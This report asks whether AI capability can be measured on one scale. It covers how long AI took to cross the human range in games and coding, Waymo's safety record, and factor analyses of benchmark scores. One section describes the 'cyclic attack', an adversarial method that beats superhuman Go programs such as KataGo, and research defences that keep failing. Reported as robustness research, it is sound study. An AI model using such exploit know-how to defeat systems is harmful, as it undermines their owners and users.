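# Is AI capability a single scale? Uneven abilities, averages and the meaning of human-level AI

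## Why the question arose: the line from mouse to Einstein

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are far better than people at some things and far worse at others, which makes their capability (what they can do and how well they do it) hard to describe as a single quantity. People often talk about it that way, as they would about height, when they call one model "smarter" than another or say a new release is "close to human level". Whether AI systems and people can all be placed on one scale affects how anyone should read a forecast that AI will reach human level in a given year.

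In this report, a task is a piece of work with an agreed way of scoring it, such as parking a car between two others without touching either. A system's capability profile is the list of its scores on many tasks, much as a school report gives one mark for maths and another for French without adding them up. The human range on a task runs from weak performers to the best; in the 100-metre sprint, that is from a slow jogger to the world-record holder. A system is subhuman on a task if it falls below that range, as a robot vacuum cleaner does at tidying a child's bedroom, and superhuman if it lies above it, as a pocket calculator does at long multiplication. Both terms apply to individual tasks, so calling the calculator as a whole subhuman or superhuman would require a rule for weighing multiplication against everything it cannot do. Calling a system "human-level" requires such a rule too.

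Machines also acquired their strengths in an order that is odd by human standards. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that machines did well early on at things people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, but did poorly at perception and movement, which come easily to people. The paradox still partly holds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, at a time when language models outscore specialists on graduate-level science questions.

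### One line for every mind

The picture behind much of the debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used to draw it in lectures. He began with the everyday scale of intelligence, a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Then he drew a longer line with the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching. The line continued to the right, towards minds more intelligent than any we know.

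Yudkowsky bases this spacing on brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic difference between them amounts to small adjustments to the same design. The step from a chimp's brain to a human one is much larger. He adds that a chimp could not tell the two men apart.

At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram, saying that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky replies in *My Childhood Role Model* that the right-hand side belongs to things like a planet-sized computer. The reply addresses how much room there is above Einstein, but the argument about AI depends on how the gap between Einstein and the village idiot compares with the gap between the village idiot and the chimp, which the reply leaves open.

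The essay makes no forecast about how fast AI will pass through the human range, but other people drew one from it. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the pace of AI, sets out the inference that if the distance from village idiot to Einstein is small, the engineering work needed to cover it should be small too, and progress around human level will look very fast. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives the sharpest version. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030, Alexander writes, then for all anyone knows it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Society would have almost no time to get used to machines of roughly human ability before it had to deal with much stronger ones.

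The forecast relies on two inferences, either of which could be wrong. The first is that similar brains have similar ability, and the second is that moving between similar levels of ability takes little development work.

### How long the crossings took

We can check this against history, since machines have already gone from weak human performance to the best human performance on several tasks. The fullest record is for chess, where players have Elo ratings that rise and fall with their results. A player who leads by *d* points can expect to score a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, or about three-quarters for a lead of 200. A beginner is rated around 800 and a world champion about 2800. By AI Impacts' estimate, machines took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800, and they did it in small steps.

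The other board games look similar. Go programs took about twenty-five years to cover most of the span from beginner to top professional. Draughts took around forty, from a 1952 program that could challenge a respectable amateur to Chinook, a world-class program, in 1994. The television quiz *Jeopardy!* provides weaker evidence. AI took two or three years to move from the lower end of champion level to beating Ken Jennings in 2011, but AI Impacts had no measure of how far a beginner stands below a champion. Its estimate of at least a decade for the full crossing depends on a guess that the distance is at least four times what AI covered in those two or three years.

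In 2020 the project re-examined these cases with more careful end points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) raised the chess figure to about 49 years, from 1957, when a program was rated around 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 against a top human rating of 2851. (Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating.) The starting point is uncertain because it comes from a diagram in one of Moravec's books that gives no source. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, arrived at more than thirty years for Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* revised the draughts figure to about 38 years. StarCraft, a video game, also took about two decades according to Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for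 AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, from the first programs that could beat a newcomer, in 1998, to the defeat of a strong professional by DeepMind's AlphaStar in 2018.

Nearly all of these are games, and most are board games. AI Impacts acknowledges this and says slow crossings may be less common elsewhere. Its later work outside games found mixed results. AI crossed the human range quickly in image recognition. In the ImageNet test, a program names five categories for a picture and scores if one of them is right. Five unpractised people, including AI Impacts staff, had a median error rate of 19%. A program beat that in 2012 with 15.3%, and by 2015 another had reached 4.5%, just ahead of a trained human annotator at 5.1%. The crossing therefore took three years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), though hardly anyone practises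 labelling pictures, so the true top of the human range could be higher. Progress was slower in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. Automated systems started just below expert level and still took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

Language models have improved faster than the game programs did. Codeforces, a programming contest website, rates its entrants much as chess rates its players. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports OpenAI's tests of its own models on simulated Codeforces contests. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, earned a rating of 808 (11th percentile of entrants). OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, reached 1673 (89th percentile), and an early version of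 its successor, o3, reached 2724 (99.8th percentile). The models made this climb in less than a year, while chess programs took nearly half a century to go between similar ratings.

The comparison is rough because the two competition sites rate different pools of players, so 1,900 points on one need not equal 1,900 on the other. AlphaCode 2, a specialised system that generated up to a million candidate solutions per problem, had also entered the human range before GPT-4o, reaching the 85th percentile. Even so, progress near the top of the human range was also fast. At the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Tokyo for a dozen or so of the world's best programmers, an OpenAI model came second in the division for open-ended problems, but the company's models were not good enough to enter the division for problems with exact solutions. A year later OpenAI's system won both divisions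 and solved two problems that no human finalist could solve, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

AI has improved at similar speeds in other subjects. When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, reasoning models had outscored the specialists. Margondai and colleagues estimate that models usually take one to two years to go from well below expert level to expert level. That interval starts above beginner level, so it covers only part of the human range.

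*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, covers a wider span. It places groups of people on the same scale as AI models by treating each group as if it were a model. On its trend line, the leading models passed average people in December 2022, well-educated people from outside the field in February 2024, and specialists in May 2025. The move from average to specialist took about two and a half years. The data are thin, with only two to four scores for most of the human groups. The lab also left out eight of the 38 available tests because people find them easy and models have found them hard, so the speed holds for the technical and scientific part of the capability profile.

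All of these crossings took longer than a month. But the language-model cases are much closer to the fast forecast than chess is, and they show that machines don't always need decades to cross the human range. They are less clear evidence of how wide that range is, because crossing time depends on speed as well as distance. Companies have put far more money and computing power into language models than anyone put into chess programs in the 1970s, so the human range could be equally wide in programming and chess, even though crossing it took two years in one and fifty in the other.

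### Why slow crossings are a puzzle

If human brains are so alike, we still need to explain why machines took decades to get from weak to strong human play in games.

Years of study account for some of the 2,000 Elo points between a beginner and a chess champion, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about the brains people have. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence might behave differently from chess for this reason, and that nobody knows how much of the large gaps between people in skilled work comes from underlying ability rather than learning.

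AI Impacts attributes the wide spread of human ability to harmful mutations. Every generation adds new mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people carry different loads of small defects. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but that does not mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Nearly identical bodies can perform very differently, and the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. A brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, and no engineer would conclude that the step between them is small. If this is right, similar brains do not imply similar ability. Alexander objects in Slate Star Codex that this still does not account for the mouse. Mutations explain why people differ from one another, but the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be vastly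 greater than the gaps between people.

Another possibility is that evolution did not shape brains for chess. Alexander compares the chess player to a child with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only *Minecraft*. When she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks inside the game, and it is very slow however fast the computer is. A weak player would then be using almost none of the brain's power, and a master a good deal of it. AI Impacts notes that the first complete chess program already played at about beginner level, which supports this explanation because it suggests that beginners are close to the bottom of the scale. Driving is harder to explain this way. It draws on sight and movement, which evolution did shape, yet Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers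 and the best.

The human range may instead really be wide, in which case Hofstadter was right about the diagram. Alexander imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that improved at a steady rate and took five years to match the chimp would need roughly another forty-five to match Einstein, most of them inside the human range. Alexander's numbers are invented, and real measurements do not settle the matter. The encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (five units against two).

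Another explanation in Slate Star Codex is that chess and driving each draw on several sub-abilities, and a machine can stay in the human range for years because its strong and weak sub-abilities average out.

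## The averaging explanation of slow progress through the human range

Alexander calls this explanation "Theory 3". It treats a task like driving as a bundle of sub-abilities. In Alexander's view, the self-driving cars of 2017 already beat people at judging distances, reacting in a split second and not getting lost, but were far worse at handling odd conditions, such as ice on the road or an animal running out. A driver's overall record combines all these abilities, so a car with great strengths and great weaknesses can have a record like an ordinary person's. In the same way, a pupil who scores 100 in maths and 0 in French has the same average as a classmate who scores 50 in both.

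If so, a machine that seems to spend decades at human level may have few sub-abilities near human level. Alexander's other example is chess, where people still played some parts of the game better than computers long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. They could use "anti-computer" strategies, which steer a game towards the machine's weak points, and a person working with a computer could beat a person or a computer alone.

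Alexander accepts that this kind of averaging happens but still finds the result surprising. Abilities far above and far below people's could add up to almost any total, so he asks why the total so often falls within the human range. In the comments under the Slate Star Codex post, he gave chess as an example. Computers check millions of moves while people rely on good rules of thumb, and he asked why two such different methods should work about equally well.

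### Which contests people notice

Several readers replied that machines usually don't move slowly through the human range. A reader called alexsloat wrote that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both sides have a chance, so nobody organises one for compiling spreadsheets or for charming voters. Another reader, Kaj Sotala, gave the example of arithmetic. "Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations. Electronic computers overtook these workers so quickly that the profession vanished, and nobody drew a graph of machines slowly approaching the level of the best human calculators.

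A third reader, jonm, listed tasks at which either people or technology was clearly better. Technology has been better than human memory at storing information since the invention of writing, and it has long been better at carrying a message between cities. In 2017, people were still far better at working out what someone else was thinking. On this view, people and technology perform about equally well on only a small minority of tasks, and those tasks stand out because the two are so close.

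The claim is hard to test because, as Sotala notes, a proper test would need a representative sample of all tasks, and nobody has a good way to say what counts as one task. It is also unclear when a tool's advantage over people counts as machine intelligence. Sam Reuben, a reader, objected that a stick has always been better than a bare hand at knocking fruit off a high branch, but few people would call that a win for machine intelligence.

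Machines also take longer to cross the human range on tasks where that range is wide, so someone who checks at a random moment is more likely to find them partway across. If machines take forty years to cross it on one task and one year on another, someone who checks on a random day in a century that includes both crossings is forty times as likely to find the slower one under way.

A reader called Eponymous accepted all this but said that, although selection explains why the contests people watch are close, it does not explain why machines take so long to get from weak to strong human play. Chess programs took about half a century, and would have taken as long if nobody had been watching.

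Selection bias could still distort the list of known crossings. One reader, D.O., suggested that computer chess attracted much interest because the machines stayed within human reach for so long. If people keep careful records mainly of long contests, slow crossings would be rarer than they seem, but the ones on record would still need an explanation.

### Twenty sub-abilities, one a year

An invented example shows how averaging could explain slow progress through the human range. It uses z-scores, which measure how far a performance is from the human average on a task, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), about two-thirds of people score between −1 and +1, and only about one in 740 scores below −3.

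Suppose a task consists of twenty equally important sub-abilities, and a machine starts at −3 on all of them. Each year engineers solve one sub-ability, raising it steadily from −3 to +3, until all twenty are solved. The average of the twenty then rises by 6/20, or 0.3 points, a year. It takes about 6.7 years to get from −1 to +1, although each sub-ability covers the same range in four months.

Halfway through, the machine has ten sub-abilities at +3 and ten at −3. Its average equals an ordinary person's, but none of its sub-abilities is near the human average. If the engineers had improved all twenty at once, the average would also have gone from −1 to +1 in four months.

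The figure of 6.7 years depends on how strongly people's sub-abilities are correlated. If each person is equally good at all of them, people's averages are as spread out as their scores on any one sub-ability. Otherwise, strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out in people too, and their averages are closer together. With *n* sub-abilities and a correlation of *r* between each pair, the standard deviation of people's averages is √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*). A correlation of 1 means that two sub-abilities rise and fall together perfectly from person to person, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

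| Correlation between people's sub-abilities | Standard deviation of people's averages | Time the machine spends within one standard deviation of the human average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.7 years |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 3.9 years |
| 0 | 0.22 | 1.5 years |

Even in the last row, the overall crossing takes more than four times as long as the crossing for a single sub-ability. This is because overall ability improves at the rate of the part that is improving, multiplied by that part's share of the task, and in this example only a twentieth of the task is improving at any time.

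Progress can also be slow without any staggering, if one strength has to make up for a weakness that never improves. Suppose chess skill is the average of calculation and judgement, and a program's judgement stays at −2. If its calculation rises by 0.2 a year, its average rises by only 0.1 a year and takes twenty years to go from −1 to +1, by which time its calculation has reached +4. Some readers thought this had happened in chess. Gerry Quinn wrote that most of the long, smooth rise in computer chess came from more computation and greater efficiency, because searching deeper could substitute for understanding a position.

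A chess program that improves one sub-ability after another can have the same rating curve as a program that only searches deeper each year, so the two histories cannot be distinguished from ratings. Distinguishing them would require scores for each sub-ability over several decades.

The example suggests that AI should cross the human range quickly when a method improves many sub-abilities together, because this removes the delay. Language models' rapid improvement at programming fits this pattern, though the money and computing power behind them could also explain the speed.

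### Why averaging alone does not lead to human level

Averaging over a machine's many strengths and weaknesses reduces extremes, but it pulls the total towards the machine's own average, which could be far above or below the human average.

Suppose a machine's twenty sub-abilities are scattered at random around some centre, with a standard deviation of 3. If the centre is the human average, 0, a single sub-ability has a 26% chance of falling between −1 and +1, and the average of all twenty has an 86% chance. If the centre is −2, those chances are 21% and 7%, so averaging makes a human-like score less likely for this weaker machine.

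The 86% is a high estimate because it is calculated as if people's averages were as spread out as their single scores. If people's sub-abilities were unrelated, their averages would cluster as tightly as the machine's, and the chance of landing within one standard deviation of the human average would fall back to 26%. Averaging raises this chance only if sub-abilities are more strongly correlated in people than in machines.

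Alexander's doubt is therefore a good objection to a simple version of Theory 3, in which strengths and weaknesses happen to balance out at human level. The staggered version does not need that coincidence, because a total that starts below the human range and ends above it has to pass through that range, and the only open question is how long that takes.

Other factors could still hold machines near human level. D.O. argued that programmers taught chess programs to judge positions by human rules, such as counting pieces and keeping bishops in the open, so the programs played at roughly human strength. Another reader, Iain, disagreed, saying that builders who relied on simple rules and fast search beat those who relied on expert advice, and that Deep Blue's designers threw out any human rule that took too long to compute. Eponymous suggested that roads and games are designed around human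 abilities, which may limit how much a machine gains from being better than people at one part of the task.

### Driverless cars since 2017

In 2015, two years before Alexander called self-driving cars stuck, a University of Michigan study found that driverless cars had accidents at twice the rate of ordinary cars, according to a news article that Sotala quoted in the thread. The driverless cars were never at fault. In most cases, inattentive or aggressive drivers hit them from behind at low speed.

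The record is very different now. By June 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for average human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower.

These are the company's own figures, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged serious enough for a typical person to report. These made up 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. Counting only such crashes, Waymo's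 cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

Both studies compare the cars with the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk or half asleep. Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes per mile than that average. The results do not show that the cars are superhuman at avoiding crashes, which would require them to beat the best human drivers too.

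The improvement is also uneven. Over the same distance, average human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The remaining failures are much like the ones Alexander described. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into standing water in San Antonio, and the current swept it into a creek. The company recalled 3,791 cars because their software could slow down for a flooded road and then drive in anyway (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). Some earlier versions instead stopped in traffic for small puddles (SFist, *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall*, 2026). During a power cut in San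 Francisco in December 2025, cars stalled because they all sent staff requests at once for help crossing intersections where the traffic lights were out.

Roadworks have caused the most trouble. Three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and in another incident a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Waymo had already made changes after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls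 On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Theory 3 still describes these cars' capability profile well, but their overall performance is no longer near the human average. A weakness affects the crash rate only if it causes crashes, and most miles involve no floods or closed lanes. Waymo says that the recent construction-zone incidents on the freeway near San Francisco caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they did not raise its crash rate, which was still falling at the time of the ban according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The regulator treated one dangerous weakness as enough to keep the cars off freeways, however well they drove elsewhere.

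Waymo also sometimes suspends service in conditions its cars handle badly. On 18 November 2026 it paused its San Francisco Bay Area service after cars stalled on flooded streets, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. While service is paused, the cars add no miles or crashes to the record. The company's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure describes driving on ordinary streets.

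### Chess teams, then and now

Chess offers a way to find weaknesses that a high overall score hides. If a person and a program together beat the program playing alone, the person must be adding something the program lacks. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that the team has to be compared with its stronger member. A weak player who teams up with a strong program will improve greatly, but that improvement doesn't show whether the program has weaknesses.

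Teams of people and computers passed this test for a while. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, such teams did better than the best humans and the best machines playing alone. The best program's rating overtook the best human's in 2006, so people could still contribute after machines had become stronger overall. Players said they had learned where they were better than their program and where they were worse.

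In the early teams, the computer calculated and checked for mistakes, while the person suggested moves and made long-term plans. But some of the human contribution may have had little to do with chess skill. Kasparov stressed that a weaker player could compensate by managing several programs well, and choosing between two programs' suggestions is a different skill from finding a good move.

As programs improved, this division of work stopped making sense. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* concludes that computers replaced people in some parts of the game and complemented them in others, and that a person's opportunity to add value may shift rather than disappear. Shoresh looked for the remaining human contribution by simulating teams that paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves, with Leela, a much stronger program that had learned by playing against itself. The simulations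 showed a high potential, in principle, for the two to do better together, but a real player would still have to recognise when to overrule a program that is nearly always right.

Kurt Dietrich, another reader of Slate Star Codex, noted in 2017 that the best chess programs still misjudged certain "fortresses". In these endgame positions, the side with fewer pieces sets up a barrier that the other side cannot break through. A person can see that the barrier will hold, but a program may keep searching for a way through.

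Chess programs therefore had uneven abilities both while they were in the human range and after they left it, so unevenness alone cannot have kept them in that range. Averaging can explain the slow crossing only if the improvements came one after another, or if a growing strength had to make up for a lasting weakness.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

The most striking weakness turned up in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any professional. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

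The attacker's method, called a cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups, a danger that amateurs easily learn to see. The attack also worked against several other top programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do it without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs.

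This weakness hardly matters in ordinary games, because such rings seldom decide the result. KataGo's rating could therefore be superhuman while this one sub-ability was subhuman. An opponent who knows the trick can make a ring decide every game, and KataGo then loses to someone it would normally beat easily, although its abilities haven't changed.

Go should be a good place to fix such a flaw, since the rules are simple and the programs are already very strong. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing the trick. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further against the improved program, using 8% of the computing power that had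 gone into the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. A new attacker won 56% of games against a still later version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched extremely deeply before each move.

The researchers also had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games even when the defender searched very deeply. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used a moderate search, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much.

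For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the program's neural network with a different type, in case the old design was the problem. The new program was strong enough to win two out of three games against professionals, but it lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. The researchers suspect the problem may come from how these programs learn. A program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that exploits what it has misunderstood.

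KataGo's developer gave another reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the research. The rings can differ in size and many other ways, and the number of combinations is enormous. An attacker needs only one that works and has little reason to look for more. To a person, the variations Tseng and colleagues found look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. The programs learned to handle the examples they had practised on but then lost to slightly different ones, whereas a human novice can learn the defence from a simple explanation.

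## Evidence that one factor orders AI models

Even if each AI system has uneven abilities, as KataGo does, the systems might rank in a similar order on different tasks. If the model that is best at maths is usually also best at coding, science questions and following instructions, one number per model is enough to rank them fairly well.

Psychologists developed a way to test for a single factor in people's abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explained the pattern. Statistically, a general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation among test scores. It need not correspond to any one thing in the brain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that several theories accept Spearman's pattern but deny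 that it has a single cause. One holds that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of those processes.

### From a table of scores to a number of factors

The analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks). Each row is one model's capability profile. Benchmarks use different units, so analysts usually convert the scores to something like z-scores, using the average and standard deviation of the models in the table rather than those of people.

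The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Principal component analysis then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model. The share of the total variance it accounts for shows how close the table is to being one-dimensional. If all *k* benchmarks correlate equally with one another, at *r*, that share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. With twelve benchmarks, it is 8% if they are uncorrelated, 50% if *r* is 0.45, and 82% if *r* is 0.8. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%, according to Krakauer.

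Factor analysis is a related method that splits the variation in each benchmark's scores into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, such as the effect of an oddly worded question. It counts only the shared part, so a share of this "common variance" is not the same as a share of the total variance. The share also depends on how many factors the analyst extracts, because a single factor extracted alone accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition.

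Even a table of random numbers has a first component that is larger than the rest, so analysts need a rule for how many components to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps any component that explains more variance than a single benchmark. Parallel analysis compares the real table with many random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if it is larger than at least 95% of its random counterparts.

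Studies of language models have found different numbers of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three, using 29 models and 27 tasks. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 models and twelve tests, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than skill at solving new problems. In 2026 Maimon and colleagues found eight factors among 60 models, using Kaiser's rule together with a second criterion. Zhu (2026) concludes in *One Capability or Many?* that the number of factors depends as much on the rule used to count them as on the data.

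### How strongly recent benchmarks correlate

Zhu's own data come from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. The July 2026 snapshot has 421 configurations with scores on most of twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, so a model that can think briefly or at length may appear more than once. The factor results use only the 96 configurations that have scores on all twelve benchmarks.

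All twelve benchmarks correlate positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance, which is as much as 9.53 benchmarks and far above the cut-off of 1.79 from random tables. The second accounts for only 0.91 benchmarks' worth, below its cut-off of 1.57. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis therefore both keep one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first is, it held 74.5% of the common variance.

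Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank customer's request in several steps or completing tasks at a computer's command line. They correlate with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, even though a person who is good at exams can be poor at a job. They do not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu fixed in advance.

Other collections of scores show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in maths nearly as well as its rank on another coding test. Krakauer found an even stronger first component, which explained 90% of the total variance, but in a table of only 19 models and five benchmarks,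 all testing knowledge, maths, science or programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmark scores can be correlated only across models that have taken the same tests, and many have not. Developers stop running old benchmarks once nearly every model gets full marks, and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by estimating model capability and benchmark difficulty together, on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite score it keeps up to date.

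The formula is

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's steepness, meaning how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

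Ho and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) at 2.65. They set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The table shows what the formula predicts for WinoGrande and two invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty *D* | Steepness *a* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
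| Invented, medium | 2 | 3 | 23% | 88% |
| Invented, very hard | 4 | 3 | 0.1% | 2% |

The same gap in capability produces a difference of 10 points on the first benchmark, 65 on the second and 2 on the third. A single benchmark is therefore a poor record of progress over many years, and combining several helps. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale if each shares benchmarks with models in between, much as two chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that came closest to reproducing those scores.

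Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included, which rules out single-purpose programs like KataGo. A narrowly specialized language model can get a low value even if it is excellent in its field. Values also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data, because it re-estimates all the models and benchmarks together.

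According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 173.4 in November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for several earlier record-holders are between three and five points wide, so a 3.6-point lead does not settle which of two models is more capable.

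The evidence for a single scale lies in how well the formula's numbers reproduce the actual scores, because the formula would produce a number for every model even if maths and coding ability were unrelated. On average, its predictions account for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also checked their capability estimates against a different measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

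### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. Some of their prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several of them do worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, but at least one of them does worse than predicted on the coding test.

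Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the same split in a principal component analysis of the data behind Epoch's index. The first component held about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive. The second was only borderline worth keeping according to parallel analysis. A model's score on this second component rose with strong results on operating a computer and office tasks, and fell with strong results on understanding video and very hard maths. The author could not say what these had in common until a colleague looked at the list and said "it's Claude". The five models highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

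Half the variance is much less than the 79% and 90% in the other two studies. The mix of benchmarks may explain some of the difference, since Epoch AI's set includes video, games and computer use as well as exam-style questions. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

To look for structure beyond the general factor, Krakauer subtracted the first component and correlated what was left. Competition maths and graduate-level science then correlated at 0.59, and primary-school arithmetic and short programming problems at 0.53. The arithmetic and the science correlated at −0.80. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which a model gains on one kind of task by losing on another.

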